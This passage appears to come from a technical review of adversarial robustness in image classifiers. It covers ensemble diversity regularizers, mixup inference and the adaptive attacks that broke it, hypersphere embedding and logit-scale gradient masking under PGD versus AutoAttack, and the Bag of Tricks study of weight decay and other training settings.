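For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel–Bethge attack. Unlike PGD, it starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the clean image. This attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. The original paper had used many attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD and ran for the same ten steps, so their agreement was weak evidence of robustness.

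*DVERGE* (2020), which introduced a competing method for training ensembles, also reports far lower figures for the diversity regularizer. A three-member ensemble kept 9.3% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0.4% at ε = 0.02. An eight-member ensemble at ε = 0.02 kept 4.9% when the attacker had full access but only 0.4% against examples transferred from another model, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Two other ensemble defenses among the thirteen did no better. One assigned each class a binary code and trained each member to predict one digit of it. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5% at ε = 0.031. The other combined networks of different numerical precision and was left with 1.5% accuracy.

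### Later ensembles under AutoAttack

Later researchers kept the idea of diversity but mostly changed what the members should disagree about. *TRS* (2021) trains members to have gradients that point in different directions and predictions that change smoothly. In its tests, the 2019 regularizer did poorly against transferred adversarial examples, the threat it was meant to reduce. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, it kept 1.2% to 1.6% accuracy under three strong attacks of this kind. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that no single member was robust in ensembles trained with DVERGE, TRS or the 2019 regularizer.

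Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, offer an explanation of why disagreement on clean images helps so little. They consider networks that output a single number f(x), with the squared error as the loss. If the output changes linearly within the attacker's limit, the worst loss is (|f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f(x)‖)², where ‖∇f(x)‖ measures how sensitive the output is to the image. For the average f̄ of m such networks, this works out to

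$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(f_j - \bar f)^2 - 2\varepsilon\, C - \varepsilon^2 G.$$

The sum measures how much the members' predictions on the clean image differ. G measures how much their gradients cancel when averaged, and C combines gradients with prediction errors. Only the terms with C and G grow with ε, so they matter more as the attacker's limit increases. The 2019 regularizer rewards disagreement on the clean image, which corresponds to the one term that does not grow. The formula is an approximation. Guo and colleagues prove that computing the exact diversity of even two networks is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for large networks.

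Their own method keeps the determinant and the entropy term but applies them to predictions on adversarial examples, and it trains every member adversarially. They tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 0.03. Accuracy was 0% with the original regularizer alone, 42.2% when it was combined with adversarial training, and 47.9% with the new method.

Most of the robustness here came from adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD, the new method scored 52.0% with its diversity terms and 50.8% without them. The 2019 regularizer with adversarial training scored 44.2% under the same attack, less than the ensemble without diversity terms. The regularizer may have reduced robustness, although other differences in training could also explain the gap.

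Another group, Deng and Mu (2023), also built on adversarial training in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. They attack the ensemble as a whole and distribute the resulting examples among its members, favoring members that already handle them well. Adding this to the 2019 regularizer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4%. The regularizer does worse with 100 classes than with ten, and they suggest this is because each member specializes in some classes, so too few members learn any given one.

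In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble member with more weight on images that two other members disagree about, since those images probably lie near the ensemble's decision boundary. They report 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.7% on clean images.

These methods are hard to rank because the same method gets very different scores in different papers. The table gives percentage scores under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, all at perturbation limits close to 8/255.

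| Method | Deng and Mu | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 regularizer | 35.5 | 36.1 | 42.2 (with AT) |
| DVERGE | 39.2 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| TRS | 9.1 | 39.1 | 32.6 |
| 2019 regularizer with Deng and Mu's addition | 40.4 | – | 12.1 |

The most likely reason is that the papers combined the older methods with adversarial training in different ways, or in some cases not at all. A comparison that changes only the diversity term is therefore more informative than the headline scores. Guo and colleagues made such a comparison and found a gain of 1.2 points.

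Later work has revived diversity only as a small supplement to adversarial training. Even the best of these ensembles scores below the single TRADES network that Croce and Hein measured at 53.08% in 2020, though that network is far larger than a ResNet-20. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes most robust ensemble methods as computationally intensive or harmful to accuracy, and proposes a way to diversify ensembles for the narrower goal of resisting transferred attacks.

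### Blending the input with other images

The group's other defense needs only one network. It builds on mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A mixture of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 70% cat and 30% truck. This encourages the network to behave linearly between training images. *Mixup Inference* (2019) also blends images at classification, whereas earlier methods passed the input directly to the trained network.

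For an input x, the defense draws K other images s₁, …, s_K, blends each with x and averages the resulting scores:

$$\tilde{x}_k = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k, \qquad \hat z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z(\tilde{x}_k).$$

If x is a clean image x₀ plus a perturbation δ, each blend equals λx₀ + (1−λ)s_k + λδ. A weight of λ = 0.5 therefore halves the perturbation, for example from 8/255 to 4/255. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the experiments used λ = 0.6, which leaves 4.8/255.

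The method has two variants. In the predicted-label variant, the other images come from the class that the network predicts for x, and the defense averages five blends. In the other-label variant, they come from all the remaining classes, and the defense averages 15 blends. If an attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the first variant blends the picture with images of cats, and the second blends it with images of anything except cats, including some dogs.

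Blending shrinks the perturbation but fades the original picture by the same factor, so the smaller perturbation cannot by itself explain any robustness. Perfect linearity would not help much either. Suppose the attacked dog picture scores 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, λ = 0.6, and the network classifies the other images perfectly. Blending with cats raises the cat score to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82. Blending equally with the nine classes other than cat gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for cat and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4/9 ≈ 0.22 for dog, so the answer is cat in both cases.

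Mixup inference works only if the perturbation loses its effect when blending moves the input far from the attacked image. The group expected this because adversarial perturbations tend to work only near the image they were made for. But an attacker who knows about the blending can look for a perturbation that works on the blended images instead.

### Attacking the blends

The strongest version of the defense used a network already trained with interpolated adversarial training, which combines adversarial training with mixup. That network had 42.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 without blending. With the other-label variant, its robust accuracy appeared to be 63.4% when the attacker did not know about the defense, and about 57% under the group's own adaptive attack.

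Tramèr and colleagues criticized the original evaluation for giving so much space to attackers who are unaware of the defense, since resisting them is easy. They also found it suspicious that the adaptive attack did little better than the unaware one. The original paper described the adaptive attack in two incompatible ways. The appendix described a single PGD attack that estimated each gradient from several blends, while the main text described several PGD attacks whose finished adversarial examples were averaged. The released code followed the main text, but averaging the results of several ineffective attacks is unlikely to produce an effective one.

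Their replacement put the blending inside the attack. At every step they drew new images, passed as many blends through the network as the defense would use, and followed the gradient of the averaged output. This steers the perturbation toward one that works across many blends. After 50 steps of size 1/255, robust accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network without the defense. They tested only the other-label variant, on the advice of its developers.

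Even the remaining 1.4 points may not be real, because Tramèr and colleagues thought that more steps or repetitions would probably lower the score further. They stopped because of the computation required. With 15 blends per step, 50 steps already take 750 forward and backward passes for each image.

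## Hypersphere embedding in adversarial training

After developing several defenses that did not require adversarial training, the group turned to it later in 2020. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) changed only the network's last layer and the loss, which added almost no computing time. They reported gains of more than five points under PGD, but most of the gain disappears under attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits.

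### From logits to cosines

In an ordinary network, the logit of class l is the dot product of the feature z with a learned weight vector W_l, plus a learned constant b_l, the bias. The dot product combines two lengths and an angle:

$$h_l = W_l \cdot z + b_l = \|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l + b_l.$$

Hypersphere embedding (HE) makes each class's logit depend only on the angle θ_l between the feature and that class's weight vector. It divides the feature and each weight vector by their lengths and drops the bias. All these vectors then lie on a sphere of radius 1, and each logit is cos θ_l, a number between −1 and 1. The network chooses the class with the largest cosine. The class vectors can still change direction during training, unlike the fixed centers of the MMC loss.

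The training loss adds a scale s and a margin m:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{l \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_l}}.$$

Training would be difficult without s, which Pang and colleagues describe as serving numerical stability. Suppose ten class vectors are as far apart as possible and a feature points exactly along its own class vector. Its cosine is 1 with the correct class vector and −1/9 with each of the others. With s = 1, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 25%, so the loss stays high even though the feature is in the best possible position. With s = 15, the value used on CIFAR-10, the probability is above 99.99%.

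The margin makes the loss stricter. For example, with two classes, the cosine might be 0.8 for the correct class and 0.5 for the other. With s = 15 and no margin, the loss is log(1 + e^(−4.5)), or about 0.011, which leaves training almost nothing to improve. With m = 0.2, the correct cosine counts as 0.6 and the loss rises to log(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.20. The network then has to move the feature closer to its class vector to reduce the loss. The margin applies only during training.

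All of this came from face recognition. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers in that field had argued that ordinary softmax cross-entropy does too little to separate features. They developed several losses based on angles, and Pang and colleagues credit NormFace (2017) for the scale and CosFace (2018) for the margin. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) could not see how its method differed from CosFace. The loss is the same, but its use in adversarial training is new. Cosines replace the logits both in the loss and in the attack that makes the training examples. Pang and colleagues define that attack using the plain cosines, without the scale s or the margin m.

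### The arguments for each part

The argument for normalizing the feature is easiest to see with two classes. The network compares them through (W₀ − W₁)·z and answers class 0 if the result is positive. This product is the length of W₀ − W₁, times the length of z, times the cosine of the angle θ between them. Lengths are always positive, so an attacker can cause an error only by pushing the cosine below zero. But the gradient that PGD follows has two parts:

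$$\nabla\big(\|z\|\cos\theta\big) = \cos\theta\,\nabla\|z\| + \|z\|\,\nabla\cos\theta.$$

The term containing ∇‖z‖ changes the feature's length, which does not affect the predicted class. Normalization removes this term, so every attack step should move toward the decision boundary, and training should produce stronger adversarial examples with the same number of steps.

Pang and colleagues tested this on an ordinary WRN-34-10, trained without attacks or normalization. After one step of PGD, its accuracy was 67.09%, compared with 62.89% when the attacker normalized the features. After two steps, accuracy was 50.37% without normalization and 33.75% with it. This supports the argument, but normalization also shrinks the logits of an overconfident network, which can restore gradients that had nearly vanished, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

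Normalization also changes which images dominate training. With ordinary softmax, easy images keep contributing to each update because longer features still lower their loss. With normalized features, the loss on easy images soon has little room to fall, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Hard images, which are mostly adversarial examples, then account for more of the update. Consistent with this, Pang and colleagues measured larger gradients on adversarial examples relative to clean images. A referee asked why extra attention to hard examples should always help, since some training images are difficult even for people.

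The cosine gives less weight to the adversarial examples that fool the network most badly than to borderline ones, because its slope is proportional to sin θ, which falls from 1 at the decision boundary (θ = 90°) to 0.5 at 150°. A variant called m-HE avoids this by replacing cos θ with −θ, whose slope is constant. It did slightly better than HE in methods that train only on adversarial examples, such as PGD-AT, but generally not in those that also use clean images.

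Untargeted attacks create an imbalance between classes because they make a model mistake a dog for a cat far more often than for a plane. A class with more images, or easier ones, tends to acquire a longer weight vector. Normalizing the class vectors to length 1 addresses this imbalance by letting training change only their directions.

These arguments treat the two normalizations separately, but neither improved robustness much alone. PGD-AT scored 53.97% under PGD-20. Normalizing only the features gave 54.46%, normalizing only the class vectors gave 53.93%, and doing both gave 58.95%. Adding the margin raised the score to 59.36%. If stronger training attacks or more attention to hard examples were the main cause, normalizing the features alone should have produced most of the gain.

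### Results by attack

The main experiments used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and added HE to three forms of adversarial training. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains on clean and attacked images together and penalizes the distance between their logits. The table gives accuracies in percent at ε = 0.031.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | FAB | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.75 | 53.97 | 51.63 | 51.23 | 52.38 |
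| PGD-AT + HE | 86.19 | 59.36 | 57.59 | 54.45 | 52.88 |
| ALP | 87.18 | 52.29 | 50.13 | 50.54 | 49.55 |
| ALP + HE | 89.91 | 57.69 | 51.78 | 51.86 | 48.64 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 56.48 | 54.84 | 53.58 | 55.09 |
| TRADES + HE | 84.88 | 62.02 | 60.75 | 53.50 | 58.13 |

Under PGD-20, hypersphere embedding improves all three methods by 5.4 to 5.5 points. Under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, the effect ranges from a 3.2-point gain to a slight loss. Under the feature attack, which works on the network's internal features, PGD-AT gains half a point and ALP loses almost one.

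The lowest score in each row is the most informative. By that measure, HE raised PGD-AT from 51.23% to 52.88%, lowered ALP from 49.55% to 48.64%, and barely changed TRADES, from 53.58% to 53.50%. One referee asked for the accuracy against all the attacks combined, which cannot be higher than these figures, but the published table does not include it.

HE also seemed to help two kinds of adversarial training that need less computation. FastAT makes each adversarial example with a single gradient step, and FreeAT uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights. On CIFAR-10, HE raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.40% to 52.55% for FastAT and from 46.14% to 50.98% for FreeAT, and m-HE added about another percentage point to each. FastAT took 11.38 minutes to train without HE and 11.48 with it.

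The largest gains were on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Pang and colleagues used FreeAT with s = 10 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 31.39% to 39.85% for a ResNet-50, and by 6.7 to 8.1 points for three larger networks. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Pang and colleagues tested the FastAT, FreeAT and ImageNet networks only against PGD, so these gains are much less certain than they look.

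### Why PGD overstated the gain

A referee warned that changing the logits can raise accuracy under PGD without making the network more robust. The MMC loss had masked its gradients because its logits were too far apart, while HE has the opposite problem of logits that are too close together.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why this matters. In terms of the logits h_l and the probabilities p_l that the network gives to the attacked image x′, it is

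$$\nabla_{x'} L = -\sum_{l \neq y} p_l \, \nabla_{x'}\big(h_y - h_l\big).$$

Each wrong class pulls the image toward itself with strength p_l. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinking all the pulls by the same factor does not weaken the attack unless they round to zero. The attack is weaker when many classes pull about equally hard in different directions.

Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.8 for its own class, 0.5 for the nearest wrong class and 0 for the other eight. If the attacker uses the plain cosines as logits, the nearest wrong class accounts for only 17% of the total pull toward wrong classes. Multiplying the cosines by 15, as the training loss does, raises that share to 99.6%. PGD on the plain cosines therefore mostly pushes the image toward eight classes it is unlikely to reach. The derivation by Pang and colleagues assumes that one wrong class dominates the gradient,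 but with plain cosines and ten classes, no wrong class can have more than 48% of the pull.

The PGD results in the table come from attacks on the plain cosines. To rule out masked gradients, Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack on the training loss, with s and m included. PGD-AT with HE then scored 55.25% after 20 steps and 52.54% after 500. They noted that both figures still exceed PGD-AT alone, which scored 53.97% and 51.63%. But the gain shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 with 20 steps, and from 6.0 to 0.9 with 500. The scale must be responsible, since the margin changes only the size of this gradient, not its direction. They did not report the same test for TRADES or ALP.

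The ablation fits this explanation better than it fits the original arguments. If only one of the two lengths is normalized, the network can still enlarge its logits through the other. The logits are confined to between −1 and 1 only when both are normalized, which is when the five-point gain appeared. The SPSA results also support this explanation, because the attack's objective was the difference between two logits and did not involve softmax. Under 80 steps, HE raised accuracy by 0.3 points for PGD-AT and TRADES and lowered it by 1.3 points for ALP. The attack was weak, leaving about 65% accuracy in every case, so this is only supporting evidence.

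The same fault turned up a few months later in GAIRAT, a 2021 defense that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied its logits by 10 during the attack and lowered its accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, PGD worked best without rescaling. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar effect in language models and recommended rescaling the logits in every robustness test.

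It is less clear how much of the ImageNet gain has this cause. With 1,000 classes and the same cosines as above, the nearest wrong class would get under 0.2% of the pull, so plain PGD could be very weak there. But later researchers measured smaller PGD gains from HE on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. Testing the ImageNet models with an attack unaffected by the scale would settle the question.

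### Scores under AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes attacks that don't depend on the scale of the logits. Pang and colleagues reported 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 trained with PGD-AT and HE, and 53.74% for a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. They described the larger network as the best so far without additional data. RobustBench also lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.74%, with 85.14% on clean images, and ranked it 62nd as of April 2026.

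Two nearby leaderboard entries use the same architecture as the HE network. Leslie Rice and colleagues scored 53.42% with early-stopped PGD-AT, 0.32 points below the HE network, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The retuned TRADES network from *Bag of Tricks* scored 54.39%. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) compared the HE network with Rice and colleagues' network under two other attacks. The HE network scored 55.33% to their 55.21% under PGD with a margin loss, and 53.67% to their 53.33% under a somewhat stronger attack related to AutoAttack.

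Even this small lead may not come from HE. Pang and colleagues trained both AutoAttack entries with a weight decay taken from *Bag of Tricks*, and they did not report results for a network trained the same way without HE. A referee also noticed that they had used PGD-AT for these entries, although TRADES with HE had done better under PGD, and asked whether PGD-AT was the more robust of the two.

Two later groups made the missing comparison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, added HE to TRADES on a ResNet-18. Fakorede and colleagues tested HE with both PGD-AT and TRADES, using a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. Although both groups were promoting competing methods, their results agree. Each pair in the table below gives the accuracy in percent without and with HE. SVHN is a dataset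 of photographed house numbers.

| Tested by | Dataset | Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 55.23 → 61.45 | 50.06 → 49.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN | TRADES | 61.28 → 67.32 | 50.82 → 51.90 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 31.39 → 31.70 | 25.04 → 23.93 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 55.96 → 59.36 | 51.80 → 51.65 |
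| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 56.48 → 61.34 | 53.06 → 52.11 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 27.72 → 30.63 | 23.89 → 23.55 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.65 → 31.40 | 24.65 → 24.10 |

HE raised accuracy under PGD in all seven comparisons but lowered it under AutoAttack in six. The exception was SVHN, where AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the PGD gain to the rescaled logits and suggest that discarding the lengths may also make it harder for the network to tell classes apart.

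These differences are small enough for training details to matter. Several of Fakorede and colleagues' PGD figures for older methods match the 2020 table exactly, so they probably copied some results instead of retraining every network. For PGD-AT with HE on a WRN-34-10, they report 51.65% under AutoAttack, while Pang and colleagues report 53.16%. This 1.5-point gap is larger than any effect of HE in the AutoAttack column.

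### Angles as an added penalty

Both groups kept the cosines in their own methods but used them differently. Xu and colleagues kept the ordinary logits and added a second cross-entropy loss on the cosines, with a weight of 0.2. They also based the training attack on the cosines. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.06% to 50.60% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.35% to 53.22% for a WRN-34-10. With PGD-AT, accuracy fell by 0.3 points for the smaller network and rose by 0.5 points for the larger one.

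Fakorede and colleagues kept HE, set the margin to zero and added two penalties to the loss:

$$L + \alpha\,(\theta'_y)^2 + \beta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\cos(W_i, W_j).$$

Here θ′_y is the angle between the feature of the adversarial example and the vector of its correct class, and K is the number of classes. The α term pulls the feature toward that vector. The β term pushes each class vector away from its nearest neighbor. It is lowest when the vectors are equally spaced, the layout that the Tsinghua group had fixed in advance in 2018.

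On CIFAR-10, this method scored 63.28% under PGD-500, 52.69% under AutoAttack, and 86.52% on clean images. It beat PGD-AT, which had nearly the same clean accuracy, by 11.5 points under PGD-500 but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Plain TRADES, which does not use angles, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 53.06%, but its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower.

The penalty that pulls features toward their class vectors raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.97% to 53.10% but lowered it slightly under PGD-500. Adding the penalty that spreads the class vectors then raised PGD-500 accuracy by 1.8 points but reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 52.69%.

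## The Bag of Tricks study of training settings

By 2020, plain PGD-AT had proved a stronger baseline than most researchers assumed. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used it to train a Wide ResNet and kept the weights from when accuracy under attack was highest, instead of the final weights. This network scored 57.7% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with a best reported score of 56.6% for TRADES. They concluded that this technique, called early stopping, could by itself match virtually all the recent improvements on PGD-AT.

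The Tsinghua group found this puzzling. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues point out that TRADES already stopped early. Its code ends training one epoch (one pass through the training images) after lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The PGD-AT networks of Rice and colleagues also did much better than those of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping, so their training had to differ in some other way.

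The most likely reason three papers ranked PGD-AT and TRADES differently is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most papers mention only in passing. Pang and colleagues give this explanation in their conference slides. Zhang and colleagues trained both methods with a weight decay of 0.0002 and found TRADES better. Rice and colleagues found PGD-AT better, but they trained it with 0.0005 and compared it with a TRADES network trained with 0.0002. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used 0.0005 for both in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a parallel study from DeepMind, and TRADES again did better.

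### Settings in published methods

Pang and colleagues then collected the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 from the papers and their code.

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 (4 methods), 0.0002 (9), 0.0005 (8) |
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Images per batch | 32 to 256 |
| Training epochs | 30 to 300 |
| Early stopping of training | 2 methods |

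The group's own training with the MMC loss was among the outliers, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a batch size of 50. Leaderboards test the networks that researchers release, so the rankings of methods partly reflected differences in these settings.

Pang and colleagues started from default settings close to those used by Rice and colleagues and usually changed one at a time. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and no additional data, mostly using a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10. By default, they ran PGD-AT for 110 epochs with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten after 100 epochs and again after 105. With these defaults, the ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 82.52% on clean images, 53.58% under PGD-10 with five restarts and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The WRN-34-10 reached 86.07%, 56.60% and 52.19% on the same tests.

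Pang and colleagues don't describe holding out images to choose each network's best epoch, so they probably chose it on the test images, which favors epochs that happen to do well on those images. The bias is likely small, because when Rice and colleagues chose the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images instead, robust accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

A bigger weakness is that Pang and colleagues report repeated runs only for TRADES on the WRN-34-10. Gowal and colleagues trained their own baseline ten times and found a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy. If other setups vary as much, two networks trained with identical settings will often differ by 0.3 points and sometimes by more than half a point.

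### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. With θ for the weights, λ for the weight decay and η for the learning rate, the loss and a plain gradient step are

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,\theta.$$

The last term shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the shrinkage is only 0.005% per update, but it accumulates over tens of thousands of updates. The penalty discourages the network from memorizing its training images. The table gives the accuracies for PGD-AT, in percent.

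| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On the WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Pang and colleagues attribute the 7-point gap to a "slightly different" weight decay, although this was a fivefold change. Weight decay varies at least as much among published methods.

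Clean accuracy was just as insensitive to the setting in ordinary training, which may be why researchers had paid it little attention. Rice and colleagues had tested only values of 0.0005 and above, so they could not have seen the harm from the lower values that most papers used.

Overfitting explains part of the effect. With a small weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy on test images starts to fall sooner, before the learning rate drops at epoch 100. To account for this, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller weight decays. Clean accuracy then matched that of the default network, but robust accuracy was still lower. They also plotted the area around individual test images and found the decision boundary was further away with the larger weight decay.

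Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind did not find the same effect. They trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-AT and measured robust accuracy with parts of AutoAttack and another strong attack. Accuracy was 50.72% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 50.80% with 0.0005 and 50.44% with 0.001. It fell clearly only at the extremes, to 45.74% with no weight decay and 47.61% with 0.005.

The cause of this disagreement is unclear. Both groups first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100. Gowal and colleagues used held-out images to choose the epoch, but that could hardly explain a five-point gap. Their network was shallower, and they used different software and a slightly different optimizer. Both studies support 0.0005 as a good choice, but the large penalty for a smaller value seems to depend on other parts of the setup.

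### The other settings

The next table shows how changing one setting in PGD-AT affects robust accuracy, in percentage points. The first two result columns are for AutoAttack, and the third is for the similar attacks used by Gowal and colleagues.

| Change | Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | – | +5.76 | +0.08 |
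| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.69 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Adam instead of SGD | −4.47 | −5.67 | – |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | – | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Eval mode for batch normalization | +0.24 | −0.26 | – |
| Learning rate warmup, 10 epochs | −0.25 | −0.23 | – |
| Attack limit warmup, 10 epochs | −0.07 | −0.31 | – |
| Weaker training attacks | −1.91 | −2.00 | – |

Apart from weight decay, only the optimizer and the weaker attacks had effects clearly larger than the variation between runs.

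Pang and colleagues tested batch size and learning rate only under PGD-10. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, the WRN-34-10 scored 56.60% with batches of 128 and 50.17% with batches of 512. The number of epochs was the same, so the larger batches meant about 11,000 updates instead of 43,000. The usual remedy is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. This brought the score back to 55.49%, so batch size matters little as long as the learning rate changes with it.

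**Label smoothing** moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Pang and colleagues suggest that it helps by making the network less overconfident, since an adversarially trained network classifies only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly. But label smoothing can mask gradients, so they tested the ResNet-18 with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten restarts. Smoothing of 0.2 added 0.6 points to accuracy under attack when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 0.35 when it used a margin loss. Gowal and colleagues saw no clear pattern. Without additional data, they found that smoothing of 0.2 helped slightly, 0.1 hurt slightly and 0.05 made almost no difference.

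The default optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries over part of each update into the next. Three variants of this method performed almost equally well. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, did much worse. Pang and colleagues tried Adam with only one initial learning rate and the same schedule, so more tuning might improve its results.

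**Activation function.** Each layer applies a simple function to its outputs, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Cihang Xie and colleagues argued in 2020 that smooth functions give more useful gradients for finding adversarial examples and updating the weights. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.96% to 50.35%, but the larger networks gained at most about half a point and sometimes lost a little. Pang and colleagues infer that smoothness helps more when the network is small.

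They also found that functions with negative outputs did worse than ReLU, but this comparison is less clean because they had to cut the weight decay to a tenth of the default for four of these functions. The default gave much worse results. In the DeepMind tests, SiLU, a smooth function with negative outputs, did best, at 51.40% compared with 50.80% for ReLU. Other smooth functions did no better than ReLU, so smoothness alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

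Batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using a mean and variance. In train mode, they compute these from the current batch and update their running averages. In eval mode, which is used at test time, they use the stored averages without updating them. If the attack runs in train mode, the adversarial examples from every intermediate PGD step affect the running averages. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend eval mode during the attack. Across six architectures, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

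**Warmup.** Some researchers raise the learning rate or the attack limit gradually from zero over the first epochs. Neither made a noticeable difference.

**Weaker training attacks.** Friendly adversarial training, a 2020 method, makes training examples milder by stopping PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. On the WRN-34-10, the three versions that Pang and colleagues tried raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to between 88.25% and 88.81%. One version lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy under PGD-10 but 2.4 under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have missed most of the loss. Stronger training attacks also gave better robustness in DeepMind's experiments, where robust accuracy was 47.91% with four attack steps, 50.80% with ten and 51.31% with 16.

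**Architecture.** Among networks of other designs, DenseNet-121 stood out for reaching 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with the default settings, 0.6 points below the WRN-34-10, which is about seven times as large.

### TRADES with a larger weight decay

Pang and colleagues then applied their findings to TRADES. The table gives their results in percent. Every run used eval mode during the attack and ReLU as the activation function.

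| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 85.17 | 54.58 | 51.54 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 85.48 | 57.45 | 53.80 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 85.48 | 53.21 | 50.59 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.43 | 57.91 | 54.39 |

The WRN-34-20 gained 3.8 points, which gave it the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of any network trained without additional data. The next four, including the group's own network with hypersphere embedding, all scored between 52.84% and 53.74%, so changing the weight decay could easily have reordered them.

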